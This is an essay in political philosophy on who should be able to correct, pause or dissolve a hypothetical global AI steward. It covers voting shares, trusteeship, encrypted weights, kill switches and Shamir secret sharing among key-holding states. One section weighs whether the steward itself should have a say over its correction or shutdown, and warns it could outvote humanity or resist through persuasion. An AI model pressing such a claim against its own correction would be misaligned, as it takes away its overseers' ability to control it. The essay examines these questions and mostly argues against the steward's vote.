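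Nobody is likely to settle this before a steward's constitution has to deal with it. Bales and Gabriel, in *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), expect that disputes over AI consciousness could be deep and hard to resolve, and they recommend continuing public deliberation. The experts who made forecasts for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) also expect the public to be split. Their median forecast was that half of citizens would want basic protection from harm for digital minds, and 30 per cent would want civil rights beyond that. It would be unwise to let control of a steward depend on a question that divides people so evenly.

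### The steward's standing over its own correction

A correction affects the steward more directly than it affects anyone else, and the steward is the one that has to obey it. If the steward passed both filters, both principles would seem to give it a say in whether humans may rewrite its goals.

There is a serious argument that the steward itself should have a say in its correction. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. A company watches her, deceives her and reshapes her goals until she is safe to sell. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs, one of which is that Emma has no say over the rules and institutions that govern her life, although a rational agent has a significant interest in having one. A steward with a mind like Emma's could make the same complaint.

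The old rule that no one should judge their own case counts against giving the steward a say. The rule applies to people who hold power on behalf of others. It can't exclude everyone with an interest, because then nobody could vote on taxes, and under the all-affected principle, having an interest is what qualifies people to vote. A judge accused of taking bribes, for example, may give evidence at the trial but may not preside over it. The steward is in the same position, because it has at most a mandate from human beings, and correction is how they check its use of that mandate. Whatever it is owed as a being with interests, holding the office gives it no claim to help decide whether it keeps it.

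Giving the steward one vote among billions would make little difference, but weighting votes by stakes might make a great deal. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people do. Suppose the steward consisted of a million conscious copies, each living through 10,000 years of experience per calendar year. In a one-year pause, they would lose ten billion years of experience, while all of humanity lives through about eight billion in the same year. If votes were weighted by the amount of experience at stake, the steward could outvote all of humanity on whether to switch it off.

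A right to be heard is much easier to defend, since the key holders would be foolish not to ask the steward how a pause would affect the medicine supply. They would have to check its answer, just as they would have to check its figures on people's stakes. The steward could also be far more persuasive than any human witness, so they might take its evidence in writing and deliberate without it present.

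The steward's statements about its own interests need similar caution. Bradley and Saad point out that an AI system's consent is worth little if its makers engineered the consent, because the system never agreed to the engineering. A steward may welcome every correction only because it was built to. If it objects, the objection may result from the fault that the correction is meant to fix, and a change to its goals could quickly turn the objection into approval. An independent advocate could speak for the steward's interests, as a guardian does for a child.

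Other protections would give the steward no power over its correction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for giving digital people rights against interference, but warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that society may owe compensation to AI systems it restricts for public safety. If people kept a saved copy of the steward, they could compensate it once the danger had passed. The key states could then end the steward's authority without destroying the steward, though they would have to guard the copy against anyone who wanted to restart it.

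### Copying and fixed voting shares

If some AI systems other than the steward qualified as persons and could vote, they could win elections by copying themselves. A million digital voters who doubled in number every month would outnumber eight billion humans after thirteen months. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that artificial persons could split into identical duplicates and merge again, so one of them could become a thousand voters just before a referendum and a single person again afterwards. It isn't clear how many votes such a being should have.

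Copying AI systems is worse than the Numbers Problem for animals in one respect, because people can do it on purpose. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds. Shulman and Bostrom argue that changing the rules need not be prejudice against machines, because we would surely change them if humans could duplicate themselves. Among other things, they suggest that anyone who makes copies should share her voting power with them.

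Making copies share one vote removes the reward for copying, but a copy that has lived separately for twenty years may be quite a different person, and she would still have only a fraction of the original person's vote. Sharing also doesn't work for new minds that a company designs from scratch, because the company has no vote to share with them.

MacAskill and Hadshar propose a remedy at the level of countries in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), as part of a plan for a coalition to build advanced AI. Each country in the coalition would get a fixed share of the votes, weighted roughly by population at the start. No country could gain voting power by increasing its population, whether it added digital citizens or raised children from artificial wombs.

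Imagine a coalition of three countries with 100 million people between them, in which country C creates 900 million digital citizens.

| Country | People at the start | People later | Later share, one person one vote | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 million | 50 million | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30 million | 30 million | 3% | 30% |
| C | 20 million | 920 million | 92% | 20% |

Fixed shares stop C from taking over the coalition by holding it to the 20 per cent it started with, but each citizen of A now has 46 times as much voting power as each citizen of C. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the shares could eventually become very disproportionate to population. The same unfairness would arise even if nobody had tried to seize power, since ordinary births and migration also change the size of countries over a century.

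Renegotiating the shares every few decades would limit the drift but would also give each country a reason to add citizens just before the talks. Fixed shares also don't protect the humans in C. Its 900 million digital citizens could outvote the other 20 million at every election and decide how the country used its 20 per cent share.

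## Whether every person governed is owed a vote

A coalition with fixed voting shares would leave out everyone whose country never joined it. The obvious alternative is a single worldwide electorate, in which every adult has a vote on correcting or dissolving the steward. The main argument for it combines the two principles with a claim about what a say has to include:

1. The steward's rulings affect or bind every person on Earth.
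2. Anyone whom a power affects or binds has a claim to a say over it.
3. A say over a power of this kind must include a say over correcting and dissolving it.
4. So every person on Earth has a claim to a say over correcting and dissolving the steward.

Premise 1 is true of a steward with a broad remit, though not of one that only divides the water of a few rivers. Premise 2 holds if either the all-affected or the all-subjected principle is true. Premise 3 is new. Suppose the steward polls every adult each year on its medicine rule and follows the result. If nine governments can reprogram the steward to ignore the poll, everyone else has a say only as long as those governments allow it.

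The conclusion is that everyone should have a say, which need not be a vote. Lagerspetz, who thinks that affected people are entitled to a hearing, could accept all four steps and offer the farmer only a hearing. Two other arguments, one about domination and one about equal status, might justify giving her a vote.

### Non-domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a *republican* idea of freedom, which he traces to ancient Rome (it is unrelated to the American party). On this view, a free person is one who has no master. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone *dominates* another person's choice if he can interfere with it more or less at will, even if he never does.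 An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions, but lets her say what she likes, still dominates her because she speaks with his permission.

A kind master still dominates the people under him. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) discusses Isaiah Berlin's view that a choice is free if every option is an open door, and adds a doorkeeper who leaves all the doors open but can shut any of them whenever he wants. A steward that controls the water gate beside every field is almost literally such a doorkeeper. It could treat the farmer well for fifty years and still dominate her, unless she had some control over it.

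Interference doesn't dominate a person who controls it herself. Suppose a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells her to return it only on a day's notice. When she refuses him a drink that evening, she interferes with his choice on terms he set and can end, so she doesn't dominate him. If his neighbours alone could tell her to return the key, he would depend on them. The farmer is in that position when nine foreign governments can correct the steward and she can't. Their power to correct it may protect them from the steward, but it leaves her dependent on them.

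This partly supports an equal vote. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites Pettit's further condition that a state's coercion avoids domination only if citizens have "equally shared control" over those in power. If the same condition applies to a steward, nine governments can't meet it on behalf of the whole world.

But according to Pettit, power over a person's choice dominates her only if the choice is one of her *basic liberties*, the choices that matter for a flourishing life in her society, such as managing her own affairs or obtaining material resources. Obtaining water and medicine plainly qualifies. A steward that only counted warheads in military depots might not dominate any farmer.

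Pettit also doesn't demand perfect protection. People have enough if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and he allows that social norms or the threat of ostracism can sometimes restrain the powerful as effectively as law. It seems optimistic to expect world opinion to restrain the key states in this way, though they might claim that it does. Most voters in a key state will never meet the farmer, whereas a rich man threatened with ostracism has to go on living in the village.

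A bigger difficulty is that one vote among five billion gives her almost no control. If the rest of the world wants the water from her river, she depends on their goodwill much as she once depended on the goodwill of the nine. So non-domination supports a worldwide vote only if it comes with guarantees that no majority can remove.

### Equal status

Niko Kolodny thinks the basic wrong is inferiority. His 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, as Pettit describes it, argues that every person has a claim against standing below another in a social hierarchy. A person can stand below someone by being in his power, or by having less power than he has over third parties. A citizen of a key state may have no power over the farmer, but he has a little influence over the steward and she has none.

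Kolodny's account is harder to extend to the whole world than Pettit's. Kolodny holds that only individual human beings in genuine relationships can be inferior to one another, and that ranking a person below a collective body is a kind of category mistake. On his view, the farmer can't be inferior to nine governments or, presumably, to a machine. She could be inferior to those governments' citizens, if living under one steward counts as a relationship between strangers who will never meet.

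The two accounts also differ if the states that hold the keys lock them away. Pettit reads Kolodny as implying that a stronger party can end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse its power. But the domination would continue, because the states could take the keys out again.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano's argument supports a vote more directly. On Rost's summary, Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can *recognise* as equal treatment. Nine governments might give the farmer's interests the same weight as their own citizens', but she would have no way of knowing. She can easily see whether she has a ballot and whether it counts as much as everyone else's. Votes weighted by stakes are much harder to check, so this argument favours equal votes wherever stakes are roughly equal, as they probably are in a dissolution.

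Erman and Furendal suggest in their 2025 essay that the answer depends largely on why we value democracy. People who value it as protection from domination will care most about guarantees, while those who value it as a mark of equal standing will care most about having a vote. In their 2026 chapter, they warn that concentrated control of AI by powerful states and corporations could entrench global hierarchies, and they argue that legitimate governance requires robust legal frameworks. For a steward, that suggests a binding right to vote, since the nine could withdraw a promise to consult.

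Openness would not be enough either. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, accept that tech companies may strengthen accountability and transparency but deny that they currently have the right kind of authority to democratise AI governance. Nine governments that published every vote would be more accountable, and the farmer would know more about their decisions, but she would still have no part in them.

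### What an argument from coercion has to prove

*Alignment* is the work of giving an AI system the right goals and limits. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask why the people an AI system affects should choose those limits instead of experts in ethics. They think the most promising answer is that leaving the choice to experts may coerce people illegitimately, but they list four claims its defenders would have to establish. Some of these claims are much easier to defend for a steward than for an ordinary product.

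| Claim | An AI assistant | A global steward |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever sets the AI's limits can coerce people through it | Only if people can't easily do without it or use another | Yes, since nobody can switch to another steward |
| Such coercion would be unjustified | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| A democratic procedure would justify it | Uncertain | Uncertain, and harder to organise |
| Experts could not avoid or justify it | Doubtful, since several different AIs could be on offer | More plausible, since one river can't have two water rules |

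Steingrüber and Baum say that an assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces nobody as long as people can easily buy the meat themselves or use a different AI. People governed by a global steward would not have those alternatives.

The second claim is harder to defend. Steingrüber and Baum connect it with moral uncertainty. They argue that if we knew which rules were right, we could justify imposing them by showing this. Because reasonable people disagree, democrats hope a fair procedure can provide the justification instead. But there are also methods for choosing under moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral theory by how likely it is to be true and picking the option with the best weighted total. A superintelligence could do this very well, but somebody would still have to choose the weights, and the farmer could ask why the nine got to choose them.

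The third claim leads to a version of the regress about who votes on who votes, since the democratic procedure itself needs a justification. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people who disagree deeply might agree on too little to regulate an AI at all. A majority vote does not require such agreement, but it leaves the losers under limits they reject. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that some mixture of expert judgement and public participation may work best, with safeguards against AI monopolies. A global steward would be a monopoly of the kind these safeguards are meant to prevent.

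### Valentini's objection to general principles

Valentini rejects premise 2. In *Who Should Decide?*, she separates who should make a decision from how to make it and what to decide. A university's choice of lecturer affects the candidates more than almost anybody, but nobody thinks they should vote on it. Whether the whole department, a small committee, or a committee that includes outsiders should decide depends on the department. Valentini thinks being affected bears mainly on *how* to decide, because whoever decides should usually take the interests of those affected into account. In her view, who should decide depends on the purpose of the practice and on what is feasible.

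Having a vote may not create an obligation either. She imagines neighbours who hold a referendum and choose an expensive scheme to beautify their street. One resident could have voted but didn't care enough to, yet it seems wrong to say that he must help pay for the scheme.

But someone who takes this approach still has to apply it to the steward, and one of Valentini's examples suggests how. In 2016 she was an Italian living in Britain, so she could not vote in the Brexit referendum or the American presidential election. She thought the American result mattered more, even to her, but she felt more aggrieved about the referendum. This was partly for a practical reason: Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas an American election open to everyone it affected would be impossible to run in today's world. She also felt that Britain was changing the terms of an implicit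 deal, because people like her had moved there trusting in the guarantees of EU citizenship.

Both reasons seem to favour the farmer. If her country closed its water ministry because a founding treaty promised her basin a share of the river, the nine states change the terms of that deal when they rewrite the water rule without her. A world that can measure and ration every river could probably organise a ballot too, as long as humans and not the steward counted the votes. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes something less ambitious, a global public consultation on AI, run mainly online because nothing else would be fast enough. The farmer also can't move out of a global steward's reach, whereas Valentini was free to leave Britain and later did.

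The objection weakens premise 2 from a rule to a presumption that other values can defeat. For the river quota, they may well defeat the claim of someone on another continent. It is much harder to find a value that justifies letting a citizen of a key state, but not the farmer, help decide whether to dissolve the steward.

### Trust and solidarity

Voters who distrust each other may not listen to one another or accept defeat, which is partly why David Miller doubts that a global electorate is always the right solution. The political theorist Sarah Song argued in 2012 that the demos should stop at the borders of the state, partly because the solidarity that makes people take part is found mainly within the state. Valentini denies that shared nationality or culture gives anyone a claim to a vote in principle, but thinks such ties may be a sign that democracy can work, because they tend to go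 with trust and common interests. She adds that democratic institutions hardly express equal respect if they predictably lead to chaos.

Humanity as a whole has little of this solidarity. Elections can work on a very large scale, as they do in India, where more than 900 million registered voters speak dozens of languages. But Indians share a state and decades of experience of handing over power after an election. If five billion people voted and a narrow majority chose to dissolve the steward, countries that relied on it for medicines might refuse to accept the result.

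How much solidarity people need depends on what they are deciding. Taxing some people every year to pay for others takes a lot of it. Voting once every ten years on whether to keep the steward probably takes less, but the losers still have to go along with the outcome, which is a reason for long notice and perhaps for requiring a supermajority.

The objection also applies to the key states, because the citizens of nine democracies on several continents don't share a language or a press either. If people may decide together only where they feel solidarity, it is unclear why these nine peoples may. A lack of solidarity would make a worldwide vote work badly, but it would also make it more dangerous for the farmer to be left out, because she could rely less on the nine peoples to look after her interests.

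### A coalition of democracies

MacAskill and Hadshar compare global democracy with rule by a coalition of democratic countries in a January 2026 note for Forethought. Their comparison concerns the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm every other military and automate nearly the whole economy, and its governing board could become a de facto world government. They describe the note as work in progress and its conclusions as "weakly held". They claim only that this possibility makes a coalition more desirable than it would otherwise be, not that it is best all things considered.

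Their least controversial argument is about feasibility. A global democracy would require the United States to give up a lot of power, and pushing hard for one might lead it to build AGI alone, which could result in something like autocracy. This prediction is quite plausible, and it gives the farmer a good reason to settle for less than a vote, but it doesn't show that she never had a claim to one. A creditor may sensibly accept half of what a bankrupt owes her, but she was still owed all of it. MacAskill and Hadshar may agree, since they would make the coalition's rule explicitly interim, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years.

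#### Orders of magnitude

Their next argument is that a coalition already provides most of the benefit of including more people. They value diversity of moral views because it allows compromise and makes it more likely that at least some decision-makers are thoughtful. Going from one ruler to 100 million people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. The Forethought note names eight countries as the most likely members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Together they have about 750 million people, so the estimate of about one more order of magnitude is right.

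The same arithmetic gives strange results for other changes to an electorate:

| Change | Gain in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| From one ruler to 100 million people | 8 |
| From the eight countries to the whole world | About 1 |
| From Germany alone to all eight countries | About 1 |
| From men only to men and women | 0.3 |

By this measure, the other seven countries should be about as comfortable letting Germany decide everything as the rest of the world should be letting the eight decide everything. Giving women the vote barely changes the result.

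The number of people included is also a poor measure of diversity. A thousand people chosen at random from the whole world might well hold a wider range of moral views than the 750 million people in a coalition of eight rich democracies. However, a reader who commented on the Forethought note suggested that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. If so, the coalition would already contain most of the world's moral views.

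But even perfect diversity wouldn't answer the farmer's complaint that other people decide about her water without her. Thousands of voters in Ohio may share her opinions about rivers, but she didn't choose them to speak for her and she can't replace them. She could accept MacAskill and Hadshar's argument about which arrangement would lead to a better long-run future and still object to being excluded.

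They add that most beings with moral status are future people, animals or digital minds, whom neither arrangement would represent. The people a coalition leaves out are therefore a smaller fraction of the total, but that doesn't justify leaving them out, because unlike future people, they could vote.

#### The survey of 24 countries

MacAskill and Hadshar's most controversial argument is that a global democracy might raise the risk of authoritarianism. In their Forethought note, they cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the army, compared with only 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

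The countries they list match a 2023 survey that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, analysed in *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew counted everyone who approved of military rule, rule by a strong leader whom parliament and the courts can't obstruct, or both. Approval ranged from 8 per cent in Sweden to 77 per cent in Indonesia and 85 per cent in India. Pew reports a median of 31 per cent across all 24 countries.

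The 64 per cent figure does not appear in Pew's analysis and probably comes from weighting each country by its population. India has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries, so on that weighting it would supply about 35 of the 64 percentage points. Without India, the figure would be about 50 per cent. The 31 per cent for likely coalition members seems to match Pew's median by coincidence. The United States, which has nearly half of the coalition's people, was at 32 per cent according to Counterpoint, a Sri Lankan outlet.

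Weighting by population is a reasonable way to predict how a worldwide electorate would vote. But Pew asked people how to govern their own country, and someone who wants a strong leader at home may strongly oppose a foreign one. Many people who approve of authoritarian government also approve of democracy. In Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* (2024), a median of 77 per cent approved of representative democracy, with majorities in every country. Since 85 per cent of Indians approved of an authoritarian system and most approved of representative democracy, at least a third must have approved of both. When Pew asked people to say in their own words how to improve their democracy, no more than 1 per cent in any country suggested replacing it.

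So the survey is weak evidence that a worldwide electorate would hand the steward to a dictator. It is an even weaker reason to deny people a vote, because the 31 per cent inside the coalition who like strong leaders would keep their votes, and Indians would get votes if India joined.

MacAskill and Hadshar have a better argument about dictatorship, which concerns leaders. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and *n* leaders would have to conspire to do it. If their chances are independent, the risk is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 per cent for four leaders. This is a good reason to share keys among several governments. However, the chances may not be independent, because allied countries can undergo the same political shift at the same time. Voters in very different countries would then be a useful check, which is an argument for including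 more of the world.

### Competence

Jason Brennan argues for *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable. In Rost's summary, Brennan holds that voters have proved so incompetent that it is right to restrict who may take part. Most people know very little about hydrology or pharmacology, so someone applying his view to the steward might let only experts correct it. They might even let the steward decide about its own correction, since it would know more than any of the experts.

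David Estlund replies that superior knowledge does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. He calls the inference that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost finds the same distinction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The court let judges consult the program when sentencing, with warnings about its limits, but the sentence had to remain the judge's decision. Estlund's reply removes one reason for giving some people a vote and not others, though it doesn't show that everyone should have one.

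Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, make the related point that judging AI governance only by its results overlooks whether its procedures are legitimate. Ordinary people may be less strict. Pew Research Center found a median of 58 per cent in favour of letting experts, rather than elected officials, make decisions, and about 80 per cent in Hungary and India. This is evidence of what people would accept (*sociological* legitimacy), not of who has the right to rule (*normative* legitimacy). Still, an electorate that appointed a panel of engineers to hold its keys, and could take them back, would be in a very different position from one that never had the keys.

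Some democrats answer that large groups are wiser than experts. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Steingrüber and Baum discuss, is one version of this argument. If each voter is right 51 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74 per cent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98 per cent. But if each is right only 49 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong at those same rates. The theorem applies to groups of experts too, and each expert is more likely to be right. The assumption of independence is especially doubtful here. If five billion people get their information about the water rule from the steward, they may all make the same mistake, and adding more voters won't correct it.

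#### When nobody can judge the steward

Rost argues that theories of government usually assume that rulers and the people they rule are roughly comparable in intelligence. Citizens often don't follow what a central bank is doing, but legislators with good economists can check whether inflation is on target, question the governors and replace them. These checks are fairly independent, so if one is weak, the others can still work. With a superintelligence, they would all depend on overseers who can't evaluate it, so they could all fail together.

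Rost distinguishes *opacity*, which better tools for inspecting AI systems might remove, from *incomprehensibility*, where people could see all of the system's reasoning and still not follow it. In the second case, judging the steward by its record is hard without knowing what would have happened otherwise, and the steward might be able to influence the statistics people use. Rost tests a steward with a limited mandate and reasonably good goals against six conditions for good government, and finds that it fails four for reasons that do not depend on how it is built. Two of these failures look like design problems, and the other two, concerning justification and domination, may need new political theory.

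If Rost is right, this counts heavily against Brennan. A minister with a doctorate may know far more than a farmer who left school at fourteen, but that difference is tiny compared with the gap between either of them and the steward. If nobody can judge the steward, expertise is a poor reason to give a key to the minister but not the farmer.

It also threatens premise 3, because a say over correction is worth little to people who can't tell when the steward needs correcting. But some of what they have to decide isn't technical. Whether children or old people should get a scarce drug first is partly a question of values, and the farmer is as entitled to an opinion on it as the minister. People can also make results easier to judge. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess outcomes, and the key states could keep a few similar rivers under human management for comparison.

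The mandate of Rost's hypothetical steward would also end unless people periodically renewed it. That helps voters who can't tell whether the steward has served them well, because its supporters would have to persuade them to keep it. But a superintelligence might be very good at persuading them.

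## Citizens of states without keys

A worldwide vote on renewing the steward's mandate could happen only if the first key holders agreed to it. Until then, most people would live in states without keys, much as most people now live in countries with little influence over how AI develops.

### Who has a seat now

In 2024 a United Nations advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives that the UN did not run. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries, including 48 of Africa's 54, had joined none. The sample left out regional agreements, so it may exaggerate how isolated some of the 118 were.

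The UN has since opened a forum to every government, which gives states without keys standing to be heard. Nearly 170 states attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). They take part on formally equal terms, as the Center on International Cooperation notes in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). But the first Dialogue ended in an 18-page summary by its co-chairs, and the second, in May 2027, is supposed to work towards "common understandings".

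These states have mostly asked for the technology. EJIL: Talk! found that governments repeatedly raised universal access to AI in their statements but said very little about where states might deal with risks to peace and security. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) adds that access without the capability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion", and asks for financing. A country with both access and capability could still have no part in correcting a system that others controlled.

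The UN also has a scientific panel on AI, which published a preliminary report days before the Geneva meeting. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres describes the panel's science as "drawn from every region, and available to every government". Such a panel could help a government without a key show that a water rule was failing, but it could not help that government change the rule.

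In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They planned the next exchange for November. A third country that suffered an AI incident would not be party to the channel.

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that China was also courting other countries with open-source AI. A government that downloads a Chinese model can modify its own copy, which gives it some real control. That control would not help much with a steward, because changing a copy in Nairobi does not change the system that closes the gates.

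Neither the Dialogue nor the US–China talks can correct anything like a steward. All governments can attend the Dialogue, but only the two with the most advanced AI take part in the talks. If a steward grew out of these arrangements, most states would probably start without a key.

### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete published plan with something like keys in it is William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought, January 2026), modeled on the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a few important decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. MacAskill calls the plan work in progress. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant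 about whether such a project is desirable, partly because companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

Nine countries would found the project. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States already share sensitive intelligence. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are essential to the supply of advanced chips. France and Italy, which had joined all seven initiatives in the UN's count, would not be founders.

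Taiwan is missing too, although it makes most of the world's most advanced chips. MacAskill leaves it out to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization, and might get a discount in exchange for providing factories. So the founders qualify mainly because the United States trusts them or needs something from them, though a country it needs can still be left out for diplomatic reasons. Neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle plays any part in the choice.

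#### Kill switches and encrypted weights

The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The project would also encrypt the AI's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that determine how the AI behaves. Decrypting them would take two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. To use it, the project would hide the decryption code *s* in a polynomial of degree five,

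*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵,

and give each founder one point on the curve. Any six points determine the whole polynomial, and so reveal *s*. Five points reveal nothing, because some polynomial passes through them for every possible value of *s*. (The arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.)

Four founders could therefore block any correction that required decrypting the weights. Six founders could decrypt them without the United States, though they might have no legal right to do so.

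MacAskill does not specify whether one government could use a kill switch alone, or whether a switch would stop every data centre or only those in that government's country. If one government could stop them all, New Zealand, with about five million people, could pause the steward for the whole world, but India could not. He suspects that the United States would reject the switches. As a milder alternative, he proposes that each founder own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own, which would let New Zealand slow the steward slightly.

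#### Who would win a vote

Votes follow equity, meaning ownership shares in the project.

| Holder | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear |
| Other countries, companies and individuals, by purchase | 23% | Only if a country buys it |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including the AI's basic goals, when to deploy it, and amendments to the founding treaty, need two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders together have 67 per cent, just over two-thirds, so if they agree, the rest of the world can't stop them.

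The founders' margin is only a third of a percentage point, however, so outsiders could matter if the founders disagreed. MacAskill doesn't say how the other eight would divide their 15 per cent. If they split it equally, each would have about 1.9 per cent, and if one dissented, the remaining founders would have about 65 per cent, short of two-thirds. The dissenter could then block the decision if nearly all the outsiders voted the same way.

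These figures assume that countries buy the whole 23 per cent. Shares that companies buy carry no votes, so each one raises the American fraction of the votes cast. Unsold shares presumably have the same effect, and MacAskill would sell the shares in stages. The figures also depend on whether the reserved 10 per cent carries votes. MacAskill writes that votes are in proportion to equity, which suggests that it does, but he also lists influence over decisions as something members get in addition to what non-members receive, which suggests that it doesn't.

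| Who holds the 23% | If reserved shares vote | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of it | US 52%, all founders 67% | US 58%, all founders 74% |
| Companies hold all of it, or nobody has bought any | US 67.5%, all founders 87% | US 78%, all founders 100% |

If the reserved shares carry votes, the United States reaches two-thirds on its own once companies hold 22 of the 23 percentage points, since 52 is exactly two-thirds of the remaining 78. MacAskill's main proposal also requires the agreement of six founders for major decisions, but his draft treaty omits this second safeguard. Read literally, the draft might let the United States amend the treaty alone on the first day, before any other country had bought a share. This looks like an oversight. Restoring the founders' rule, or counting votes as a fraction of all equity, sold or not, would easily fix it.

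If the project's AI became the steward, changing one river's quota would probably be an ordinary decision, so the United States could make it alone. The United States would need the agreement of five other founders only if the change required altering the weights instead of giving the steward a new instruction. A new medicine rule could be ordinary or major, depending on whether it changed the AI's basic goals. Dissolving the steward would presumably take a treaty amendment.

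#### India's share

Suppose the man in the democracy without keys is Indian. By UN estimates, India has about 1.46 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, while the nine founders together have about 770 million, or 9 per cent of the total.

MacAskill would distribute half of the reserved 10 per cent equally among countries and half by population. With 193 countries, India would get about 0.03 per cent of the equity from the first half. It has about 18 per cent of the world's population, so it would get about 0.89 per cent from the second. Its total would be about 0.9 per cent, or about 1 per cent if the founders took nothing from the reserve, which MacAskill also leaves open. If these shares carry votes, each American would have more than 200 times as much voting power as each Indian.

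India could buy more shares, but it might need to do so just to get a seat on MacAskill's board of governors. The board has a representative from every country with more than 1 per cent of the *investment*, and India would get its reserved shares without investing anything.

#### The defence from feasibility

MacAskill admits that his choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI. In the footnotes, Forethought bases this defence on the assumptions that such a plan can't succeed without the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence than the plan gives it.

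Both assumptions are plausible, but like the case for a coalition of democracies, they bear more on what people should settle for than on what they are owed. They support giving the United States 52 per cent, but not the plan's exact threshold for major decisions. If the threshold were 70 per cent, the United States would still win every ordinary vote and could still block every major decision. To pass one, the founders would need three percentage points from the rest of the world. The United States might dislike having to seek that support, but doing so would probably be a smaller concession than letting eight other governments switch off its data centres.

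### Five ways to represent people without keys

#### Key states as trustees

The key states might promise to act as trustees for everyone else. MacAskill and Hadshar propose something close to this in their Forethought note on world government. Countries outside the project would get major benefits from AGI and credible reassurances that nobody would violate their sovereignty. One reason is that excluded countries might otherwise steal the weights or attack the data centres.

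The British government made a similar case to its American colonies. In 1765 Thomas Whately, a Treasury official, argued that Parliament "virtually" represented the colonists, just as it represented the great majority of people in Britain, who had no vote either. Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, replied that British voters and non-voters paid much the same taxes, so Parliament could hardly oppress one group without hurting the other. But a tax on Americans, he argued, might lower taxes in Britain, and then British voters would welcome it.

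Dulany's objection applies directly to the medicine rule. If the nine states moved a scarce drug from patients abroad to patients at home, their own voters would gain. Trusteeship is safer for a pause, because a pause would suspend the steward's rules in the key states too, though richer countries could cope with it more easily.

Ordinary trustees also answer to a court, which can remove them. A treaty could create such a court for the key states, but it would work only if they obeyed its rulings while controlling the most powerful system in the world. Without such a court, trusteeship satisfies neither principle, because the key states would consider the farmer's interests without giving the farmer a say.

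#### Reserved votes

Reserved votes at least give keyless states something to bargain with when the founders disagree. But under MacAskill's plan, the founders could take those votes away. Deciding whether a country is in good standing counts as a major decision, which the nine founders can pass together. A country that loses its standing also loses its equity and its access to AI-related trade, and a government that expected to lose both might hesitate to vote against the founders.

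A stronger version would give keyless states a guaranteed block of just over a third, or require a majority of them to approve each major decision. To match this on the technical side, the project could split the decryption code into two random numbers that add up to *s*, divide the first among the founders by Shamir's method, and give the second to a council of keyless states. Neither group could then decrypt the weights without the other.

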